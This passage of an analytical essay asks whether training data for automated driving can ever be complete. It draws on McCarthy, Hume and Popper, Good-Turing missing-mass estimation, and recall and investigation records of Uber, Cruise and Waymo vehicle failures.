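McCarthy rejected the seemingly simpler approach of calling bridges and sea monsters improbable. He argued that people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider such possibilities, so they usually have no set of possibilities to which they could assign probabilities. Probabilistic methods had nonetheless become clearly preferable in many applications by the end of the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003). McCarthy's argument still applies to conditions that nobody has thought of, since nobody can estimate their individual probabilities, but it doesn't rule out estimating their total probability.

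### Why observation cannot finish the list

David Hume gave the classic reason to doubt that developers could turn the conjecture into knowledge by collecting data for long enough. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that to infer anything about unobserved cases from observed ones, we have to assume that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Any evidence for that assumption also comes from observed cases, so the justification is circular.

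In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Karl Popper emphasised that a single counterexample can refute a universal claim, such as "all swans are white", but no number of confirming examples can verify it. "No relevant condition is missing from the data" is also a universal claim. A million uneventful miles of driving cannot verify it, because a single electric scooter could still refute it if the data contain no scooters.

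Some universal claims can be verified, however. Popper set apart claims about a limited number of things in a particular place and time, such as a claim about the height of everyone now alive on Earth, because somebody could in principle check them one by one. Completeness relative to a list is such a claim, since an auditor can check all 1,728 combinations in the traffic-sign example. Completeness relative to the world is arguably one too, because a fleet of cars will meet only a limited number of conditions while in use. But developers could check that claim only after the last car had left the road, which is too late for a safety case.

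The asymmetry also limits what proponents of the open-world argument can claim. "Every dataset for an open environment is missing something" is itself a universal claim, so finding gaps in a thousand datasets would not verify it. Refuting it would require showing that one dataset is complete, which is impossible if the argument is right. Observation therefore can't settle this claim either way, which is another reason to prefer the weaker conclusion that nobody can prove a dataset complete.

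Hume's and Popper's reasoning applies equally to the claim that a bridge will stand tomorrow, and people sensibly use bridges. On its own, that reasoning gives no more cause to worry about road data than about anything else engineers rely on. The reason for particular concern about roads is closer to McCarthy's observation that people keep thinking of new qualifications. Bridge engineers have a well-tested theory of which loads matter, whereas developers of perception systems have lists of relevant conditions that have repeatedly turned out too short. Unlike Hume's problem, this is evidence about a particular field and could change.

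### Classifiers with a fixed list of answers

Many learned systems have something like a closed-world assumption built in. A classifier with 43 classes of traffic sign typically calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If there were only three classes, and an image scored −4 for "stop", −6 for "give way" and −7 for "speed limit", softmax would give "stop" about 84%. Scores of 10, 8 and 7 would give the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. The percentages leave no share for "none of these", so the classifier can label an unfamiliar sign "stop" with fairly high confidence.

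*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) distinguishes the closed-world assumption about facts from the domain closure assumption, which is that the individuals in a database are the only ones that exist. A classifier with fixed classes makes a similar assumption about classes. Planning software makes the closed-world assumption when it treats the road as clear because a detector reports no object, which is the same inference as in the example of the flight to Toulouse.

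In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues tried to drop the assumption that every class appears in training in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. Open-set recognition means classifying images from known classes while rejecting images from classes absent in training. A simple linear classifier divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far it lies from any training example. Scheirer and colleagues added a second boundary parallel to the first, so that only inputs between the two received the label. This removes much unjustified labelling, but the region between the boundaries still extends without limit in directions parallel to them.

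They also proposed a measure of how open a recognition task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the system has to recognise. With 43 training classes, the same 43 as targets and 86 classes in the test, openness is 1 − √(86/129), or about 0.18. If the test contains only the 43 known classes, openness is 0. Experimenters can calculate openness because they chose the test classes. Nobody knows how many classes there are on a public road, so the measure is useful for comparing experiments but can't show how open the road is.

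To reject unfamiliar inputs, a system must also detect that they are unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) argues that a model should in effect output "I don't know" when it cannot make a correct prediction, and observes that most models in practical use lack this ability. In one demonstration, a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was high for some digits and low for some clothes, so any cut-off strict enough to reject those clothes would also reject some digits. Open-set recognition therefore replaces the assumption that there are no other classes with the assumption that members of other classes will look different enough to detect. The new assumption is weaker and more realistic, but developers can't test it on classes nobody has thought of.

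### Where the analogy breaks down

Logicians ask whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. A trained network doesn't derive its outputs from its training examples in that way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the products of machine learning typically bear no discernible relation to logic. A flight database reliably returns the flights entered in it and can't supply the details of any others. A network, by contrast, can be right about conditions missing from its data, and it can also miss a stop sign in fog after training on thousands of foggy signs, so adding examples of a condition doesn't guarantee that the network will handle it.

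In a non-monotonic logic, someone can correct a general rule by adding an exception and leaving the rule in place. But when developers correct a network by retraining it on snow scenes, they change parameters that the network also uses in fog. Its performance in fog may improve or get worse, so they have to test it there again.

The analogy fits the safety case much better than the network, because a safety case consists of sentences and inferences. If engineers write that their experts found no further triggering conditions and conclude that there are none, they are using circumscription, whatever technology the car contains. McCarthy's work gives them good reason to treat that conclusion as a working conjecture and to withdraw it when an electric scooter appears. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, accepting a plan is risky in a way that accepting a proof is not. The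 size of the risk depends on how often unlisted conditions occur and what happens when they do, and engineers have to measure both.

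## How much of the world is missing from a dataset?

Nobody can list all the conditions a dataset lacks, but statisticians can estimate how often a system will encounter one. They estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all conditions that do not occur in a sample. If the missing mass is 0.01, about one new scene in a hundred will show a condition absent from the data. To estimate it, an engineer has to assign each scene to exactly one condition, such as one cell of the traffic-sign grid.

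Alan Turing developed the usual estimate of how much is missing from a dataset while working on the Enigma cipher, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why the estimate works, but Good later forgot the details. Ecologists now use it for undiscovered species, and linguists use it for unrecorded words. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies it to false statements by language models.

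### Counting the conditions seen once

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of conditions that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the size of the sample. Suppose ten road scenes include five in clear weather, three in rain, one in fog and one in snow. Fog and snow each appear once, so the estimate is 2/10. This makes sense because two of the ten scenes, the one in fog and the one in snow, would each have shown a new condition to someone who had seen only the other nine.

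The algebra is short. If a condition has probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore the sum, over all conditions, of

p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance that the condition appears exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the n samples could be the one that shows it. Adding this up over all conditions gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by n gives the sum of

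p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is exactly the expected missing mass of a sample with n − 1 members. When n is large, removing one member hardly changes the expected missing mass. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018) show in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* that the estimate is on average too high by at most 1/n.

Suppose a developer has a million independent samples, in which 2,000 conditions appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 2,000/1,000,000 = 0.002, so about one new sample in 500 should show a condition that is not in the data.

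This calculation does not use the number of unseen conditions. The 0.002 could consist of 20,000 conditions that each turn up once in ten million samples, or of two billion conditions that each turn up once in a trillion. Either would produce roughly 2,000 conditions seen once. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) proves that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on the expected numbers of conditions seen once, twice, three times and so on. The number of conditions in the world affects only a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Even the conditions seen twice barely matter in a large sample. If there were 1,000 of them in the example, the correction to 0.002 would be about two in a billion.

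This answers part of the open-world argument. An auditor still can't count the missing conditions, but can estimate what fraction of future scenes will show a condition the dataset represents, even if there are infinitely many conditions.

Statisticians can also put an upper bound on how common any single unseen condition is. If a developer names a condition in advance and it never appears in n samples, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"), or three in a million for a million samples. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives a similar bound for the most probable unseen condition, however many unseen conditions there are. For a million samples, this bound is about 14 in a million. A missing mass of 0.002 would then have to be spread over at least 140 or so conditions.

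### What a million samples can certify

An estimate can be right on average and wrong for a particular dataset, so a safety case needs an upper limit. Bubeck and colleagues prove one that holds for every possible distribution of conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass is no greater than

G + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n),

where G is the Good-Turing estimate. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(4/δ) is about 4.38. With a million samples, the added margin is 2.414 × √0.00000438, or about 0.0051. The developer in the example could therefore certify a missing mass of at most about 0.0071, or one new sample in 140.

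Even if no condition had appeared exactly once, the limit would still be 0.0051. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to one in a million would take about 25 trillion samples, which makes this a poor way to certify a car.

Sharper bounds improve this considerably. Chang and colleagues describe an approximate 95% interval based on the normal distribution,

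G ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of conditions seen once and twice. If N₁ is 2,000 and N₂ is 1,000, the margin is about 0.00012, some forty times smaller than before, and the missing mass lies between about 0.0019 and 0.0021. When no condition has appeared exactly once, they use an interval based on the Poisson distribution, whose upper end is about 3.7/n. A million samples would then support a limit of 3.7 in a million instead of 5,100 in a million.

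These intervals are approximate, and Chang and colleagues note that no exact ones are known. The theory behind them relies on assumptions about the distribution that a developer can't check, although a rule for choosing between the two intervals worked well in most of their simulations. They also report a bound by Favaro and Naulet that holds for every distribution. If a million samples contained 100 conditions, none of them exactly once, this bound would be about 0.00034. That is fifteen times lower than the limit from Bubeck and colleagues, but about ninety times higher than the Poisson limit. An assessor who insists on a guarantee without assumptions about the tail has to accept 0.00034 instead of the Poisson limit.

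*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.61/n for n samples, and that no estimator can get it below 0.25/n. For a million samples, the typical error in the worst case is at least 0.0005 whatever method the developer uses. But the proof uses distributions in which as much as half of the probability is missing, so the result doesn't rule out much smaller errors when little is missing.

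The other result applies directly to small missing masses. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can achieve a small percentage error for every distribution, however large the sample. The proof uses pairs of distributions whose probabilities roughly halve at each step. Both can produce exactly the same sample even though one has a missing mass 1.4 times that of the other, so any estimate based only on the sample must be wrong for at least one of them. This is a serious obstacle to precise estimates, but less so to a safety case, which needs only an upper limit and could allow for a factor of 1.4.

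The Good-Turing estimate is most dependable when the tail is heavy, meaning that rare conditions are so numerous that their combined probability stays significant. Mossel and Ohannessian point out that the estimate is accurate in percentage terms for such distributions, but not for those whose tails shrink as fast as the ones in their examples. The estimate therefore suits open environments, where proponents of the open-world argument expect a heavy tail.

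A dataset that was complete relative to the world would have a missing mass of zero. None of these methods can give an upper limit of zero, so a developer can show at most that the missing mass is probably small. The conclusion that nobody can prove completeness therefore still holds, although it may not matter much if the limit is low enough.

### Two worlds with the same rate of surprises

Whether more data will lower the limit depends on the tail. Koopman's slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), compare two imaginary worlds in which an automated car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each kind once every 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, and the car meets each once every 100 billion miles. Before testing, nobody could tell the two worlds apart by counting surprises.

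The developers then drive a billion test miles and afterward fix every kind of surprise they met. The table shows the expected results if surprises occur independently and every fix works.

| | World with 100 kinds | World with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between meetings with one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises before fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
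| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | nearly 100 | 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Miles between surprises after fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

In the world with 100 kinds, the car meets each kind about ten times, and the chance of missing a particular one is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The developers will almost certainly fix them all. In the world with 100,000 kinds, they fix 995 problems, almost ten times as many, but the car is only 1% better. Koopman concludes that these fixes bring "no real improvement". Making that car ten times safer would take 230 billion test miles, compared with 230 million in the world with 100 kinds.

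A developer can't know in advance which world is the real one, but the test log contains strong evidence. Suppose each mile is a sample, and its condition is either "nothing surprising" or one kind of surprise. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 kinds appear exactly once in a billion miles, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0.99 new surprises per million miles, almost exactly the rate that remains after the fixes. In the world with 100 kinds, the log will usually contain no surprise that occurred only once. The Poisson interval then gives an upper limit of 3.7 surprises per billion miles, or one every 270 million miles. The true rate is far lower, at one every 22 billion miles, but even the upper limit is a large improvement on one per million.

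The comparison shows that a process of driving, failing and fixing would not work if the tail were heavy, but it doesn't show that real roads have a heavy tail. The slide on the real world is headed "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* says only that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety that way. By 2026, Koopman expected the tail on real roads to be heavy.

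Real distributions could also lie between the two worlds. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) shows how to forecast the benefit of more data when probabilities fall off as a power law. The developer divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the number seen at least once. The result, α, measures how heavy the tail is, and the missing mass shrinks roughly in proportion to n to the power of α − 1.

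Suppose the million samples in the earlier example contained 10,000 conditions, of which 2,000 appeared only once. Then α is 0.2, and a second million samples should reveal about 1,490 further conditions and cut the missing mass by 43%, from 0.002 to 0.00115. Reducing the missing mass to one in a million would take about 13 billion samples. If 8,000 of the 10,000 conditions had appeared only once, α would be 0.8, the missing mass would start at 0.008, and doubling the data would cut it by only 13%. These forecasts assume that the power law still holds for conditions much rarer than any in the data, which nobody can check in advance.

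### The answer depends on how conditions are divided

All these calculations assume that somebody has decided when two scenes show the same condition. If every scene counts as "a road", there is only one condition and the estimated missing mass is 0. If every distinct image counts as its own condition, every condition appears once and the estimate is 1. Depending on how conditions are defined, the same photographs can give any estimate between 0 and 1.

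Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) reason in *Blind-Spot Mass* that one example of a condition may be too few for a machine-learning model to learn from, so they set a threshold. The blind-spot mass at threshold 5 is the total probability of all conditions with fewer than five examples in the data. At threshold 1, it equals the missing mass.

Pal and colleagues used three small datasets. One had 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. Another had 1,533 recordings of two people from PAMAP2, a public collection of similar data. The last had 275 hospital admissions from a public sample of the MIMIC-IV database, and the condition was the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. At threshold 5, the blind-spot mass was about 95% for both the wrist recordings and the hospital admissions. They conclude that such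 gaps are a general property of machine learning in deployment.

The data don't support such a broad conclusion. Of the 275 admissions, 95% is 261, which leaves only 14 with a diagnosis code that occurred at least five times. Those 14 can have involved at most two codes. With so few patients and so many possible diagnoses, data from almost any hospital would produce a high figure. Pal and colleagues also divided the wrist recordings more finely for this comparison than in the rest of the paper. A coarser division would have given a lower figure, so the close match between the two datasets is less impressive than it looks.

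The 95% is not a Good-Turing estimate either, although the paper presents its method as a Good-Turing framework. Pal and colleagues used each condition's share of the sample as its probability, so a condition that never occurred in the sample has a probability of zero and adds nothing to the total. The figure therefore describes how thinly the sample covers the conditions it contains and leaves out the conditions it lacks.

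Their experiment with PAMAP2 is more informative. They first defined a condition as an activity, which gave 14 conditions. Adding the tilt of the sensor, in six ranges, gave 44 combinations that appeared in the data, and adding the intensity of movement, in three ranges, gave 78. The recordings stayed the same, but the average number per condition fell from 110 to 35 to 20, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. Refining the conditions can never lower the blind-spot mass, because when a condition is split in two, neither part can have more examples than the whole.

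Researchers on automated driving have met the same problem. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues trained a neural network to sort recordings of highway traffic into categories, and varied the number of categories. They then calculated how many recordings a developer needs to be confident of having seen every category above a chosen probability. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets, each holding one random card, someone must buy to complete a set. With 64 equally common cards it takes about 304 packets on average, and with 256 it takes about 1,570, so four times as many categories need about five times as much data.

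The task is harder because real categories are not equally common. When Roßberg and colleagues increased the number of categories from 64 to 128 and then 256, the scenarios within each category became more alike, but more of the categories were rare and more data was needed. A developer can therefore make a dataset look more complete by using broader categories, as happened when the traffic-sign developers merged the wildlife warnings. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 200,000 highway scenarios in only ten categories. Coverage could reach 100% under certain conditions, but the paper leaves measuring completeness to future research.

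One response is to replace fixed categories with a measure of similarity. Yi (2026), in *Good—Turing for neighborhoods*, estimates the probability that a new observation will resemble one that occurred exactly once, or any other given number of times. As in the example with ten road scenes, the method removes one observation at a time and checks it against the rest. Yi proves that the worst-case error shrinks with sample size at the same rate as in the classical version, even when groups of similar observations overlap. For observations that resemble one seen once, the typical error with a million samples is at most about 0.005.

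This removes the sharp boundaries between damp and wet roads, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar before looking at the data. A measure that leaves out whether a stop sign is fixed in the ground or held by a worker will count the two kinds of sign as near-duplicates. Wiesbrock's stopping rule would give that decision a firmer basis if developers had enough failure data to apply it.

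The Good-Turing method has a mixed effect on the open-world argument because it can account for conditions that nobody predicted, but not for those that nobody recognises as new. A developer doesn't need a complete list of conditions to make the estimate, since annotators can add new ones as they appear. If they notice an electric scooter and give it a new label, it counts as a condition seen once and raises the estimate. But if they file a snowy scene under "no rain, no fog", it counts as another example of a familiar condition and the estimate stays the same.

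### What the estimate assumes about sampling

The derivation also assumes that the samples are independent, but frames recorded from a car are not. A million frames of video at 30 frames per second cover just over nine hours of driving. If an electric scooter is in view for three seconds, it appears in 90 frames, so it doesn't count as a condition seen once. Hardly anything appears in exactly one frame, so the estimated missing mass would be close to zero after a single day of driving. Counting each encounter as one sample is much better, but then the developer has far fewer than a million samples. Encounters on the same drive may also share weather and traffic.

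The problem can arise in ordinary text too. Chang and colleagues randomly split each of two celebrities' posts on X into two parts, and used one part to predict how many new words the other would contain. The other part contained more new words than the 95% interval allowed. They suggest that some names and topics are briefly popular and appear in only one post, though the approximation behind the interval may also have contributed. Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence may be unrealistic for words, and treat it as a simple case on which others can build. *Just Wing It* (2024) addresses sequences in which each item depends on the one before. For these sequences, the existing guarantees for the Good-Turing estimate hold only under restrictive conditions.

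The estimate also holds only if the distribution stays the same. If a fleet collects its data in Phoenix in summer, the estimate applies to further driving in Phoenix in summer, not to Boston in winter or to Phoenix after a new kind of vehicle goes on sale. Developers can partly deal with this by sampling from everywhere they intend to operate and repeating the estimate regularly.

Even a perfect estimate would give only the frequency of unseen conditions, and not how the system handles them. Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy into two parts:

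accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered conditions + B × accuracy on the rest,

where B is the blind-spot mass. They call the result a ceiling on accuracy, but the equation is true of any model and sets no limit by itself. If B is 0.95 and the model is right 99% of the time on well-covered conditions and 90% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 90%. If it does equally well on both, the gaps cost nothing. What the missing mass does provide is a worst case. If it is 0.002, unseen conditions can cause errors in at most one sample in 500, even if the model gets every one of them wrong.

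The missing mass also doesn't measure harm, so some engineers weight conditions by severity. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery wins. A Powerball ticket has a 1 in 292,201,338 chance of winning the grand prize, so a record of a million tickets would almost certainly contain no winner. The unseen grand prize would add only about three billionths to the missing mass, yet it is the main reason people buy tickets. Similarly, a missing mass of one in a million could consist entirely of harmless oddities or entirely of situations in which the car hits a child.

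## What do the failures of deployed automated vehicles show?

If gaps in training data put people at risk, the record of cars already driving on public roads should show some of the consequences. A robotaxi may fail because its training data contained nothing like the situation, which is how people often explain these failures, but it can also fail in conditions that its developers knew well and filmed many times. The table lists five explanations and the evidence that would support each.

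| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The condition was missing from the data | A search of the training set finds few or no examples |
| The network learned the condition poorly | The training set has many examples, but the network still gets the condition wrong |
| The design left the condition out | The software had no provision for it |
| The car planned badly | The car detected the condition and then chose the wrong action |
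| Remote staff or fleet managers made a mistake | Logs of requests, replies and decisions about where to send cars |

Companies seldom publish their training sets, so outsiders can rarely search them. Outsiders have to rely on news reports, investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the recall reports that manufacturers file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These documents contain much more about what a car detected and did than about its training data.

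### Uber and Cruise

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop, since a car braking hard from 45 mph can do so in about three seconds. But investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019).

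The condition was not rare, since people cross roads outside crosswalks every day. The record suggests that the design failed to account for it, and more photographs of jaywalkers alone would probably not have fixed that. The NTSB mainly blamed the human operator, who was supposed to be watching the road but was looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. The case is good evidence that developers can overlook even obvious conditions, which is a different problem from the world having too many conditions to list.

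A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involved a much rarer condition. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise said in its recall notice the following month that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to move the car out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

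This case comes close to what the open-world argument predicts, because few engineers would have thought to list a person trapped under the car after somebody else's collision, and the training data may well have contained nothing like it. Still, the car's rule for what to do after a crash was dangerous whenever the software misjudged the crash. A rule to stay still unless the car could confirm that nobody was underneath would have prevented the dragging without any new training examples.

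### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Drivers encounter such buses often, and many pass them illegally. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of every kind (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

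Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and made the car drive on to clear the road.

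This explanation doesn't involve missing data. The car had already stopped, or was stopping, for the bus, so it had recognised that it should yield. The feature for priority vehicles had also existed before August without causing this behaviour, and the training set is unlikely to have lost its examples of school buses between releases. Waymo may have trained the new prediction method on different data, which its report doesn't discuss, but the fix it described was to stop the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying still.

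However, the recall probably doesn't account for every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault. In a letter of 20 November that NHTSA published, the school district counted 19 violations in Austin alone. The two counts are not quite comparable, because not every violation leads to a citation. But the district's head of transportation told Ekbatani that some cars had not stopped at all before passing, whereas Waymo described cars that stopped and then set off too early. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

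The violations continued after the update. Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, so later violations are stronger evidence. Ekbatani reports a total of 24 by the middle of January, which means five more in about eight weeks. This was slower than the 1.5 a week that the district had calculated in November, although schools were closed for part of the time. Audacy reported another violation on 25 March 2026.

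In December the school district had tried to help by lending Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed. Ekbatani describes the session as a test of the software, but a March 2026 *Wired* article presented the district's help as a failed attempt to train the cars. Koopman cites that article as a sign that a system may still mishandle an edge case after being trained on it. Koopman tentatively attributes this to end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor readings to driving. Such a system can learn an unwanted behaviour, and engineers may then struggle to work out which new data would remove it.

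A four-hour session is a poor test of whether more data would help, because two cars in a car park record very little compared with a fleet on the road, and there is no public account of whether Waymo trained on the recordings. The episode does show that a common condition went on causing failures for months, even though the company knew about it and could film it on request.

The best-documented violation had another cause, a wrong answer from a remote worker. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students in Austin. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No",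 and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The immediate mistake was the human agent's, and no amount of training data would have corrected it. But the car had to send the agent a question about a bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms in good light, which suggests that the software was less confident than it should have been. The network may have learned the condition poorly, or Waymo may have set a cautious threshold for requesting help. Either way, the wording of the question shows that Waymo's list of conditions included a school bus with active signals.

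### Closed lanes, hand signals and floods

Roadworks, like school buses, are familiar to drivers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones that spring. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said this happened because the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

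The "and/or" leaves open whether the cars saw the roadworks and planned badly or did not recognise them at all. The remedy addressed both possibilities with better recognition, new priorities and lower speeds wherever a car might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. The authorities had planned the Phoenix closures, so fleet managers with good information could have kept the cars away even if the software had not recognised the roadworks.

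All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (KQED, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the corrections made after May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

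By the autumn, Waymo had at least 13 failures of its own to learn from, so freeway closures in general can't have been new to it, though particular layouts may have been. A school bus looks much the same everywhere, while cones, signs, lorries and temporary lights can be arranged in a vast number of ways. Missing data is therefore a more plausible explanation for the failures at closed lanes than for those involving school buses, but an outside observer couldn't distinguish it from poor learning or bad planning.

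The department also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes behind them. No cone or sign marks a traffic break, so a driver has to work out from the patrol cars' movements that passing is not allowed, much as Koopman's driver has to notice whether a worker is holding the stop sign.

Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for cars failing to stay stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected the software for this problem before it filed the recall. The reported problem with the buses was also a failure to stay stopped, so the software may be generally weak at deciding when a stop is over, though the public accounts don't establish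 this.

Another recall involved a flooded road, Koopman's example of a condition that a car would have no basis for responding to without the right training data. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The car therefore had some basis for responding, but it only slowed down when it should have stopped.

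Waymo changed its operating rules the same day to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, and said it was still developing a permanent fix. Someone who knew only that a robotaxi had driven into a flood would probably have guessed that its training data lacked floods.

### A whole fleet stuck at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and blocked traffic. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, writes that Waymo had not trained its cars for a citywide power cut, but offers no evidence about the training data. Waymo gave a different explanation a few days later. It said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to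 go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

If Waymo's account is right, the cars could handle each junction, but the company had too little remote help for all of them at once. Koopman made a similar point in an interview with Yoshida. If 98% of cars cope with a dark junction, 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 still don't. Unlike human drivers, who react to a surprise in different ways, cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

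Defenders of the open-world argument could reply that nobody had listed "hundreds of other cars are also waiting for an answer" as a condition. That is fair, but it is a condition of the whole service. No camera on a single car could have recorded it, so even a dataset with a million dark traffic lights would not have included it. The power cut is therefore a reason to doubt that developers can foresee everything, but it is a poor example of a gap in training data.

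### Is every mistake an edge case?

Koopman would count nearly all of these failures as edge cases. Koopman defines an edge case by the training data, not by rarity, so a car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect "has by definition encountered an edge case". Others use the term more narrowly. According to Tech Brew, many robotaxi mishaps, including the trouble with school buses, aren't edge cases because the situations are relatively common.

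Koopman's definition is broad for a practical reason. Companies have used "edge case" as an excuse, implying that a failure was too unusual to matter. The broad definition removes that excuse, so engineers have to deal with each failure whether or not anyone thinks it was rare. This is a sensible rule for a safety programme.

"Under-trained" is much less useful as a diagnosis, because it can mean two things. It can mean that the data contained too few examples of a condition. Someone with access to the data could test that claim by counting the examples, if there were an independent standard for how many are enough. It can also mean only that the training, whatever it consisted of, did not produce the right behaviour. In that sense every mistake is a sign of under-training, and no evidence could show otherwise. If an auditor found 100,000 clips of stopped school buses in Waymo's data, a defender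 of the diagnosis could still say that was too few.

A defender could also describe the condition in more detail. Waymo's data surely contained school buses, but perhaps no bus on the far side of an undivided road with three cars passing it, as in Austin on 12 January. If the description is detailed enough, no dataset contains the scene, for the same reason that finer categories can push an estimate of missing mass towards 1. Saying that a condition was missing is informative only if somebody fixed its description before the failure.

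The exception for equipment defects doesn't help much either, because the same facts about the cars give different results depending on what counts as an equipment defect. In its recall reports on buses, construction zones and floods, Waymo described its software's behaviour as a defect and estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had it. If faulty software counts as an equipment defect, none of those failures was an edge case, but if only broken hardware counts, as Koopman probably intends, they all were.

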